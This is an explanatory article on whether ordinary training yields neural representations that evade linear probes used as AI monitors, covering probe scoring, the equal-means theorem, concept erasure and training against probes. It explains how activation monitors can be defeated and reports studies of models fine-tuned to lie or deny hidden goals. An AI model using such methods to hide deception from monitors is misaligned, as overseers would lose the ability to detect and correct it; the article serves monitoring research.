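# Would ordinary training ever produce representations that evade linear probes?

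## What a linear probe reads and the ways it can fail

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the internal state of a neural network, such as whether a sentence the network is processing is true or whether its current answer is a lie. Researchers fit the probe on labeled examples and then apply it to new ones. Probes take little compute and do not depend on the network's text output, so AI developers have started to use them as monitors. A probe is useful only if the network represents the property in a form that a very simple classifier can pick up. Networks could in principle represent information in other ways. It is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces such representations, and whether training a network against a probe makes them more likely.

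### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for each token at each layer.

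Transformer layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

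Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, so every number it takes in is a weighted sum of the stream's entries. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of these entries, but from outside the model. The individual entries have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A probe therefore has to find a direction, since there is no reason to expect "truth" to sit in any single entry.

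### The probe and how researchers fit it

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes in work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of a network and recorded how well it predicted what was in the picture. They compared probes to thermometers because the measurement never influences the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers, almost never rising along the way. The training objective directly pushed only the final layer to be linearly readable, so readability in the earlier layers was a by-product.

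The probes kept improving at later layers, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the earlier one it is computed from. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time. A linear probe measures only the information that a linear classifier can use, so a network could hold plenty of information that the probe misses.

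For a yes-or-no property the probe computes a score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where h is the activation, w a list of weights and b a constant. The activations with s = 0 form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) at right angles to w. The usual way to choose w and b is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and looks for the weights that minimise the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) over the labelled examples, where y is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if not. This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. That is a real convenience here. If a linear probe fails on plenty of good data, the optimiser is probably not to blame.

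A nonlinear probe has a curved or bent boundary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses one formula for linear and nonlinear probes, w·φ(h) + b. For a linear probe, φ(h) is h. For a nonlinear probe, it is ReLU(Eh + e), a layer of intermediate features with every negative value set to zero. Nonlinear probes can read more, but Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give the standard reason for using linear ones, which is that the success of a flexible enough probe may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network had already computed.

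It also matters when researchers fit the probe. They fit a frozen probe once and keep it as the network changes. They fit a fresh probe to the activations of the changed network. A property is linearly decodable if some linear probe, fitted on suitable labelled data, can read it.

That last definition is weaker than it sounds. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe could recover the two quantities underlying the inputs almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. A successful probe may therefore reveal little about how a network organises its knowledge. This is modestly helpful for monitoring, because a property can be readable even when the network has no dedicated direction for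 it.

### Scoring a probe

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three lies score 4, 2 and 1, and two honest answers score 3 and 0. The lie scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Medical researchers use the same measure to compare diagnostic tests, and *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that it is equivalent to a standard rank statistic.

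Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0 ranks every pair backwards, and flipping the sign of its weights would make it perfect on the same examples. A value far below 0.5 therefore does not mean the information is missing.

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) notes that a threshold can also fail when the network is updated. An update that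 raises every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged but can push harmless prompts over the threshold.

### Why anyone would monitor activations

One reason to use probes is that they cost little to run, since the network already computes the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini. The best designs, more elaborate than a plain linear probe, performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

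A monitor that reads only the text can find a request for help with a cyberattack, but it may not be able to detect a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. Both versions denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no text-only monitor could have told them apart. A probe on the activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

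That probe was a small transformer that read many layers and tokens at once, so a linear probe might not have done as well. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested averages of single-layer linear probes on Chinese-developed models that gave false answers to politically sensitive questions. Every kind of probe they tried reached at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of these models.

### Four ways to fail

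Here, a representation evades a probe when the network still encodes a property but the probe can't read it. The term doesn't imply intention. A probe may score at chance because of evasion or for several more mundane reasons, and a toy network with two-dimensional activations is enough to show the difference.

The toy network plays a game adapted from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). The network is given the position of a switch, on or off, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. It should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. The monitor has to read the switch's actual position. At the start, the first coordinate of the activation is 1 if the switch is on and −1 if it is off. The second coordinate is 2 if the game calls for the answer "on" and −2 if it calls for "off". All four combinations are equally common. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 reads the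 switch perfectly.

| Case | Switch on | Switch off | AUROC, probe in use | AUROC, new linear probe with suitable labels | AUROC, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2), (1, −2) | (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent | (0, 2), (0, −2) | (0, 2), (0, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moved | (2, 1), (−2, 1) | (2, −1), (−2, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguous labels | as at the start | as at the start | 0 with rivals | 1 | 1 |
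| Nonlinear | (1, 2), (−1, −2) | (1, −2), (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the absent case, the network has dropped the first coordinate and kept only the answer it should give. That answer alone gives no information about the switch, so every classifier, however flexible, scores 0.5. The information is missing at that layer and position, so this does not count as evading the probe.

In the moved case, the two coordinates have swapped places. The frozen probe now reads the called-for answer, which doesn't predict the switch, so its accuracy falls to chance. A fresh probe with w = (0, 1) is perfect. A fresh probe can also recover the original scores after any rotation, stretch or shift. If every activation h becomes Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix, then the weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the constant b′ = b − w′·c give every input the same score as before. Such a change can therefore ruin a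 frozen probe, but it cannot hide a property from all linear probes unless the network also bends or folds the space.

Representations move in real networks, and movement that leaves their content intact is usually called drift. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that retrained probes recover most of what frozen probes lose after fine-tuning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that applying an affine map, Ah + c, restored them. Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason to expect this at the final layer. They prove that if two models always give the same output scores, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by such a map.

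A probe can also fail because the researcher's labels are ambiguous, even though the network is unchanged. If all the labelled examples come from conversations with allies, "the switch is on" and "the game calls for the answer 'on'" give every example the same label, and the data contain only the points (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Logistic regression, with the usual penalty on large weights, then gives a w that points along (1, 2). With a rival, the switch is on at (1, −2), which scores 1 − 4 = −3, and off at (−1, 2), which scores 3, so the ranking is backwards. Jayabahu got an AUROC of 0.006 this way from a model trained by reward to lie to rivals, and 1.000 from probes fitted on allies and rivals together. A new probe fitted to the old labels will repeat the mistake. Some failures on unfamiliar inputs probably have the same cause. For example, the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short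 prompts may have failed on long ones because the training labels also fitted something that only holds for short prompts.

In the nonlinear hiding case, the first coordinate is 1 when the network is talking to an ally and −1 when it is talking to a rival, and the second still holds the called-for answer. The switch is on whenever the two have the same sign, so the product h₁h₂ is 2 for "on" and −2 for "off". A nonlinear probe can find that product, but even a fresh linear probe does no better than chance. Whatever its weights, its scores for the two "on" points lie at equal distances above and below b, and so do its scores for the two "off" points. Flipping the signs of both coordinates therefore turns each pair of an "on" point and an "off" point into another such pair, with the difference between the scores reversed. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the "on" point scores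 higher, with ties counted as half, so it is always 0.5. The two classes also have the same mean, (0, 0), so logistic regression on the four points returns weights of zero.

Of the four cases, only this one would mean that ordinary training produces representations that evade linear probes, and it takes some work to establish. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a failed linear probe as weak evidence that information is absent. The failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point, and it is equally weak evidence that the information is hidden. A stronger case for hiding would need new linear probes to fail on labels that separate the property from others it could be confused with, a nonlinear probe to succeed on held-out data, and evidence that the nonlinear probe did not compute the answer itself. It would also help to test other layers, since a monitor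 can use whichever layer is easiest to read.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the property is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. Linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network encoded whose piece it was linearly, and the color follows from that once one knows whose turn it is. But a linear monitor built to detect black pieces would still have done badly.

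### Three conditions of training

Training is ordinary if its objective doesn't depend on a probe or monitor. This includes training a language model to predict the next token, and reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving problems or for winning a game by lying, as long as no detector affects the reward. If ordinary training produced nonlinear representations that linear probes miss, it would be because that form was useful for the task or because nothing ruled it out.

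Training puts the most direct pressure on a probe when the developer adds the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, and lets the gradient flow back through the probe into the network. The gradient of w·h + b with respect to h is w, so each update pushes the activations in the direction of −w to lower the score. In the toy example, a penalty on w = (1, 0) pushes the first coordinate down. The network can lower the score by changing its behaviour or by keeping the behaviour and shifting that coordinate, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two. Developers can freeze the probe, keep updating it, or replace it after every step, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* finds that the choice matters a great deal.

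A detector, either a probe or a monitor that reads text, can also set rewards or labels. It scores a finished response, and the score either enters the reward or decides which of two responses is labelled better. Training then makes the favoured responses more likely, and the activations change only as far as that requires. Because no gradient passes through the detector, the pressure on any particular direction in activation space is much less specific than it would be from a loss that backpropagates through the detector.

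Alain and Bengio anticipated this issue near the end of their paper, where they suggest training a model to make certain layers less useful to linear classifiers and ask whether this would handicap the model or whether it would adjust easily. Later researchers have deliberately built networks that hide information from probes (engineered obfuscation). These networks show that such hiding is possible, but not how often training produces it when nobody is aiming for it. Two questions remain, and the evidence for them is quite different. One is what forms of representation ordinary training produces, and whether any of them defeats a fresh linear probe. The other is what changes when a probe or another detector becomes part of the training signal.

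## The exact condition for defeating every linear probe

A linear probe fitted in the usual way does no better than a constant guess exactly when the network's average activation is the same whether or not the property holds. This result comes from research on concept erasure, in which researchers edit activations so that classifiers can no longer read a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proved it while deriving the smallest such edit. We can therefore check whether ordinary training has defeated every linear probe by comparing averages instead of searching over all probes.

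### The equal-means theorem

Let y be 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the rest, let p be the share of examples with y = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two classes. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never larger than the average of their losses. Most losses that researchers use to fit probes, including logistic loss, are convex. A constant guess gives every example the same score.

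No linear probe beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the two class averages are equal (μ₁ = μ₀). With more than two classes, all the class averages must be equal. The proof requires only that the averages exist and that every class occurs.

Suppose first that the positive and negative examples have equal means, μ₁ = μ₀, and take any probe with weights w and constant b. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss on the positive examples is at least the loss at their average score, w·μ₁ + b. Likewise, the average loss on the negative examples is at least the loss at w·μ₀ + b. These two scores are equal, so the probe does no better than giving every example that same score.

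For the other direction, start logistic regression at the best constant guess, where w = 0 and every example gets the probability p. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is then

E[(p − y)h] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where E stands for the average over all examples. If the means differ, this is not zero, and a small step of w in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ brings the loss below that of the constant guess. So the constant guess can only be optimal if the means are equal.

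The same expression gives the link to covariance. For entry i of the activation,

Cov(hᵢ, y) = E[hᵢy] − E[hᵢ]E[y] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ᵢ − μ₀ᵢ)

which is the gradient with its sign reversed. Equal means and zero covariance between the label and every entry of the activation are therefore the same condition. It is also equivalent to every linear score having the same average in both classes. The nonlinear case of the toy network meets this condition.

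### What equal means leave open

The restriction to convex losses matters. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is +1 for 90% of the examples in class A, −9 for the other 10%, and always 0 in class B. Class A averages 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as B, so logistic regression returns a weight of zero. Yet a threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies 90% of A and all of B, and the activation used as a score has an AUROC of 0.9. Accuracy, which is not convex, counts every error equally, but logistic loss grows with the size of the error, so for any nonzero weight the rare −9s add at least as much loss as the common +1s remove.

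*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures ranking rather than convex loss. The toy network's nonlinear case kept every linear probe at 0.5 only because it had a symmetry as well as equal means. A developer who suspected something like the +1/−9 pattern could clip extreme activations before fitting the probe. With a floor of −1, class A averages 0.8 and logistic regression works again. Clipping technically makes the probe nonlinear, but it adds almost no computation.

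Means that are equal over a whole dataset can also be unequal within parts of it. In the toy network's nonlinear case, a linear probe fitted only on conversations with allies recovers the switch perfectly. He and colleagues found a much weaker version of this in chest X-rays. They took embeddings (the vectors an image model computes for each picture) and equalised the means of patients with and without a chest tube. A logistic regression given both the edited embeddings and the diagnosis (collapsed lung or not) still ranked patients by tube status within the two diagnosis groups, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530. They prove that some leak of this kind is unavoidable if tube status is associated with the diagnosis and the edited embeddings still carry a linear signal for the diagnosis.

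A classifier trained on the edited activations for another purpose may also recover the erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a two-class logistic model cannot do this under certain assumptions, but that a model with more classes sometimes can, indirectly.

### Erasing a concept on purpose

Erasure methods impose equal means deliberately. An early one, iterative nullspace projection, fits a linear classifier, deletes its direction from the activations, then repeats with a new classifier. This can remove far more than the concept. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, but classifiers still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

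LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs one step:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE removes a single direction for a yes-or-no property, and it removed 17 directions for parts of speech in BERT. LEACE changes the activations the least, on average, of all edits of the form Ah + c that equalise the means.

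A small example shows how LEACE preserves information. Let h₁ and the label be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let h₂ be their sum. Setting h₂ to zero would erase the label, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces h₂ with h₁, which also erases the label, with a mean squared change of 1.

LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender from short biographies processed by BERT. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

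Nonlinear classifiers usually still recover the concept. He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, covering 85 pairs of attributes. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new photographs, where the means are only approximately equal, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran a similar test in *MANCE* on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy. After LEACE, a new nonlinear probe was on average about 19 percentage points more accurate than the majority guess. That average includes sycophancy, for which linear erasure was already enough.

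Researchers have also tried to block nonlinear classifiers with kernels. A kernel method in effect computes a fixed set of nonlinear features from the activation and then applies a linear method to them. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, erased gender from word vectors with seven kernels and kernel combinations. Before erasure, classifiers identified a word's gender association more than 99% of the time. Afterwards, a classifier with the same kernel as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75% accuracy, depending on the kernel. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 97%, whichever kernel the eraser had used. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that the method fails because linear erasure in one set of features protects only against classifiers that are linear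 in those features. They instead aim to make the activation fully statistically independent of the concept.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem", but progress has been quick since then. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from BERT to about 56%, close to chance, while keeping accuracy on profession at about 74%. The best method of Avitan and colleagues left no leakage on average in 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept, and lowered accuracy on a control task by at most three points. Both groups measured success with probes they trained themselves, so a stronger probe might still recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues note that in the worst case an activation could contain a property in encrypted form, which no practical classifier could read.

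Matching more statistics across classes can backfire. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a method that equalizes the classes' covariances as well as their means, and finds that the method can add label information to the higher-order statistics. According to EleutherAI's summary of the paper, more sophisticated architectures learn to use this information.

The recovery results suggest that ordinary training may produce representations quite close to ones that evade linear probes. Deleting one direction from the 768-dimensional image embeddings was enough to turn a linearly readable attribute into one that mostly only nonlinear classifiers could read. But the attribute was linearly readable to begin with, and someone needed labels to find the direction and remove it.

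### Would ordinary training get there by itself?

Three roughly correct premises suggest that ordinary training would rarely produce equal class means, though all three are weaker than they look. The means would have to match in every dimension of the activation, nothing in the loss rewards a match, and small changes to the weights would break it.

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, μ₁ = μ₀ is a set of 4,096 equations, and randomly drawn weights would essentially never satisfy them all. There are fewer equations if the activations only vary within a smaller subspace. A more serious problem with this counting argument is that the equations can all hold for a common reason, such as the network having no information about the property at that point (the absent case).

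Symmetry is another, and it is the best objection to the argument. Suppose a network represents temperature along one direction, and an example is labeled positive if the temperature is unusually high or unusually low. If the two extremes are equally common and equally far from the middle, both classes have the same mean. The same is true of the exclusive-or of two balanced, independent properties, if the network represents each property along a direction and adds the two. Such labels meet the condition automatically, in every dimension at once. Changing the weights moves or stretches the directions without separating the means, so the premise about small changes fails too. An imbalance in the data does separate them, as does a network that computes the combined property and gives it a direction of its own.

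The loss in ordinary training depends on what the network outputs, so almost by definition nothing in it rewards equal means. The outputs can even require the means to differ, because a language model computes its score for each possible next token as a linear function of the final, normalised activation. If a property changes the average score of any token, the means at that point must differ. This doesn't guarantee different means for a property that the model represents but that doesn't affect the output, such as a goal it has learned to deny.

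Suppressing a property at the output doesn't seem to equalise the means either. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested unlearning methods, which try to make a trained network forget something, on an image classifier. Two of them reduced the classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but new linear probes on its internal features still identified 75% and 70% of those images. Another method, SCRUB, lowered the probe's accuracy to 46%, close to the result for a network retrained without the class.

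*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested whether image networks that learn one task after another lose concepts from earlier tasks or only change their form. A linear map from the new representation back to the old one restored about as much as a three-layer nonlinear map, which often did slightly worse. This is more direct evidence that ordinary training tends to move information without encoding it nonlinearly, although a more expressive map might have recovered more.

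A small change in the weights generally breaks the exact equality of the class means but leaves them nearly equal, which may be enough to defeat a monitor. Suppose the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the distance between the means after the rescaling that LEACE uses. At δ = 0.2, the AUROC is only 0.56.

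Even near-equality is hard to reach in high dimensions, however. If the means differ by just 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,096 uncorrelated directions, δ is 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2 and the AUROC is almost 0.99. To keep δ below 0.2, the typical gap per direction would have to be below about 0.003 standard deviations. But the developer has to estimate the gap from labelled data, and with 400 examples split evenly between the classes, the sampling error would be about twice the 0.05 gap. A probe trained on few labels could therefore miss a property that a probe trained on more labels would detect easily.

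The argument is therefore reasonably strong for properties without a symmetry, provided the developer has plenty of labels, but it gives little reassurance for symmetric properties.

### Engineered obfuscation compared with ordinary training

The biggest difference between ordinary training and deliberate attempts to defeat probes is the objective. Someone who wants to equalise the means can satisfy all 4,096 equations by removing one direction. Developers can also optimise a network to defeat a given probe. Ordinary training has neither objective, so it would have to reach equal means through a symmetry or as a side effect of something that helps with the task.

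Engineered obfuscation also uses information about the property or the monitor. LEACE needs labelled examples of the property but not the weights of any probe, since it works against all linear probes at once. The kernel experiments show that an eraser can protect poorly against a type of probe it was not built for. A single frozen probe is easier to evade, because only its score matters and the rest of the activation can differ between the classes, but ordinary training has no access to a probe.

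Erasing linear information can make a model's predictions much worse if the model relies on that information. Removing gender from BERT's final layer barely affected the prediction of professions. But when Belrose and colleagues erased linear part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the number of bits the model needed to predict each byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Predicting from token frequencies alone would take 2.90 bits. Some of the increase probably occurred because the model had already finished training and couldn't adapt to the erasure.

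Someone who wants to hide a property may accept a higher loss, but in ordinary training, gradient descent tends to undo changes that raise the loss. This could change if the network were free to learn another encoding during training. Belrose and colleagues proposed building erasure into training, and left open whether optimisation would circumvent the erasure by encoding the property in a completely nonlinear way.

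## Why ordinary training favours linearly readable features

Linear probes can read many properties from language models' activations, from the sentiment of a film review to the latitude of a city, even though nobody trains the models for this. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If training pushes features into this form for some general reason, representations that evade linear probes should be rare. The two main explanations are based on the transformer architecture and the training objective. Both work fairly well for the last layer, but neither settles how earlier layers represent features.

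### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak claim that directions represent some or many of the features a network uses from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them. Smith considered the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong" in place of "could be wrong".

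The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent as points on a circle. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some" features it covers. They propose tying each claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one distribution of inputs. The feature is then linearly represented if some linear readout predicts it with an average error below a chosen tolerance.

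This is the version that matters for monitoring. A developer who wants to detect lies with a linear probe needs only the features that represent lying to be linear, and learns little about them from the fact that many other features are.

The strong version could also be false even if linear probes could read every property. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where the network embeds features linearly in its activations, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. A probe needs only linear accessibility. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a linear feature can occupy several dimensions. They also show that a probe's weights and a steering vector (a vector researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour) are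 different kinds of object. If every activation h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe's weights follow the inverse-transpose rule given earlier. So steering successfully along a direction is not direct evidence that the same direction works as a probe.

### The architectural argument

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers have linear representations because they communicate through linear maps. One of these maps is in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head adds

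Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V hⱼ

to the activation of token i, where aᵢⱼ is the weight the head gives to token j. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O don't depend on the input. For given attention weights, then, the head only applies a linear map to each hⱼ. The other map is the output layer, a matrix W_U that turns the final activation into token scores.

Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem is about "communicable" features. A feature f is communicable through the output layer if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and there are weights φ such that

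φ·W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the activation in context c and g turns each value of the feature into a number. The theorem states that the part of the activation relevant to f always lies in the same subspace, whatever the context. For a yes-or-no feature, this subspace is a single direction.

To prove this, we define w = W_Uᵀφ, so the condition becomes w·h(c) = g(f(c)). Two contexts with the same feature value therefore have the same w·h, and their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. The readout uses only the component of h(c) along w, and w depends on the feature and the model but not on the context.

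The problem is that the condition on w already describes a linear probe. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so W_Uᵀφ can normally be any direction at all. Assuming that φ exists then amounts to assuming that a perfect linear probe exists, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to explain. (Read literally, the condition is even weaker, since φ = 0 satisfies it if g gives every value the number zero. Saurez and colleagues presumably mean g to give different values different numbers.)

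The architecture forces some properties to be linearly readable at the output, because no later layer could decode a nonlinear code. The log-odds between two tokens, say "yes" and "no", are (u_yes − u_no)·h, where u_yes and u_no are the corresponding rows of the unembedding matrix W_U and h is the final, normalised activation. If a model favours "yes" when a property holds and "no" when it doesn't, u_yes − u_no is a linear probe for that property. This applies only to properties that the next token reveals.

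The linear map in attention is much less restrictive. It can carry a nonlinear code intact, although it can't turn it into a linear one. In the nonlinear case of the toy network, the switch is on when h₁ and h₂ have the same sign. A head that copies both coordinates to another token also copies the information about the switch, even though no weighted sum of the coordinates reveals it.

A feed-forward layer can then use that information. In these layers, which alternate with attention, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero (ReLU). Two neurons are enough to recover the switch:

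ReLU(2h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−2h₁ − h₂)

The sum is 4 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off, so the network can use a property that no single direction represented in the layer's input. If the layer writes this sum to the residual stream, a linear probe can read the switch from that point on. The layer could instead use the switch in a larger calculation and write only the result.

Saurez and colleagues support the weak hypothesis better with their experiments than with their theorem. They took the direction for each class from a bare word such as "France", then used these directions to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", without training a classifier. The best attention head in Meta's Llama 3 8B was right 84% of the time for six classes of animals, 83% for five countries and 52% for six emotions. Guessing would be right 17% to 20% of the time. Picking the best head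 for each task inflates the results somewhat, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

### Modular division with a nonlinear output

Saurez and colleagues also tested a two-layer transformer with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. They trained it on division modulo 97. Given a and b, it had to find the number c for which b × c and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. They trained a linear probe on the same activations that fed the nonlinear network, and blocked the probe's gradients so that it could not influence the transformer.

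The nonlinear output reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while the linear probe reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the transformer arranged its representations of the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

A circle is useful for this task because every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one particular number. Dividing therefore means subtracting exponents, which a network can do by rotating around the circle. The answer is also easy to read linearly. If the activation contains cos θ and sin θ for the answer's angle θ, a linear classifier can give each candidate c the score

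cos θ cos θ_c + sin θ sin θ_c = cos(θ − θ_c)

and the right candidate gets the highest score. In the run where the probe failed, a plot of the embeddings showed scattered points instead of a circle.

In this example, ordinary training produced activations that support nearly perfect answers but that a linear probe decodes poorly. A linear code could also have solved the task, but training sometimes produced a different solution.

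However, it is a weaker example of nonlinear hiding. With about 97 possible answers, guessing would be right only about 1% of the time, so the probe's 20% accuracy means a good deal of information was still linearly readable. The nonlinear output may also have done part of the division itself, in which case the probe would have failed because the transformer had not finished computing the answer. Saurez and colleagues also take their comparison with linear outputs from earlier work on modular arithmetic, not from matched runs of their own.

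Language models normally have linear outputs, so their final activation can't encode the next token in a form that only a nonlinear output could read. But the experiment may be more relevant to their middle layers. A linear probe at layer 10 of a 40-layer model has 30 layers after it, which together act as a very powerful nonlinear output and could decode a representation that the probe can't. The experiment makes such representations more plausible, but it doesn't show that language models actually use them.

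### The argument from the training objective

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, locate the cause in how models learn to predict the next token. In their simplified account of language, the context and the next token both reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is about royalty but leaves the gender open, and the word "king" or "queen" then settles that too. The model gives each context x a vector f(x) and each token y a vector g(y), and predicts

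p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

This function, which turns scores into probabilities, is called softmax. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next. For two tokens that differ in only one concept, the formula gives

ln[p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

Suppose the concept is independent of all the others and the model has learned the right probabilities. Then in any context that doesn't determine the concept, the log-odds are the same for every such pair of tokens, whether "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". All the difference vectors g(y₁) − g(y₀) must therefore have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of them. But independence is a strong assumption, and Jiang and colleagues note that the matching log-odds it implies may not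 hold in real language.

Their other argument relies on gradient descent instead. When the context settles the concept, one token in each pair should have a probability of zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. In effect, each difference vector has to separate the contexts where the concept is true from those where it is false. If the context vectors are held constant, gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. That direction is unique and the contexts are the same for every pair, so all the difference vectors end up pointing the same way.

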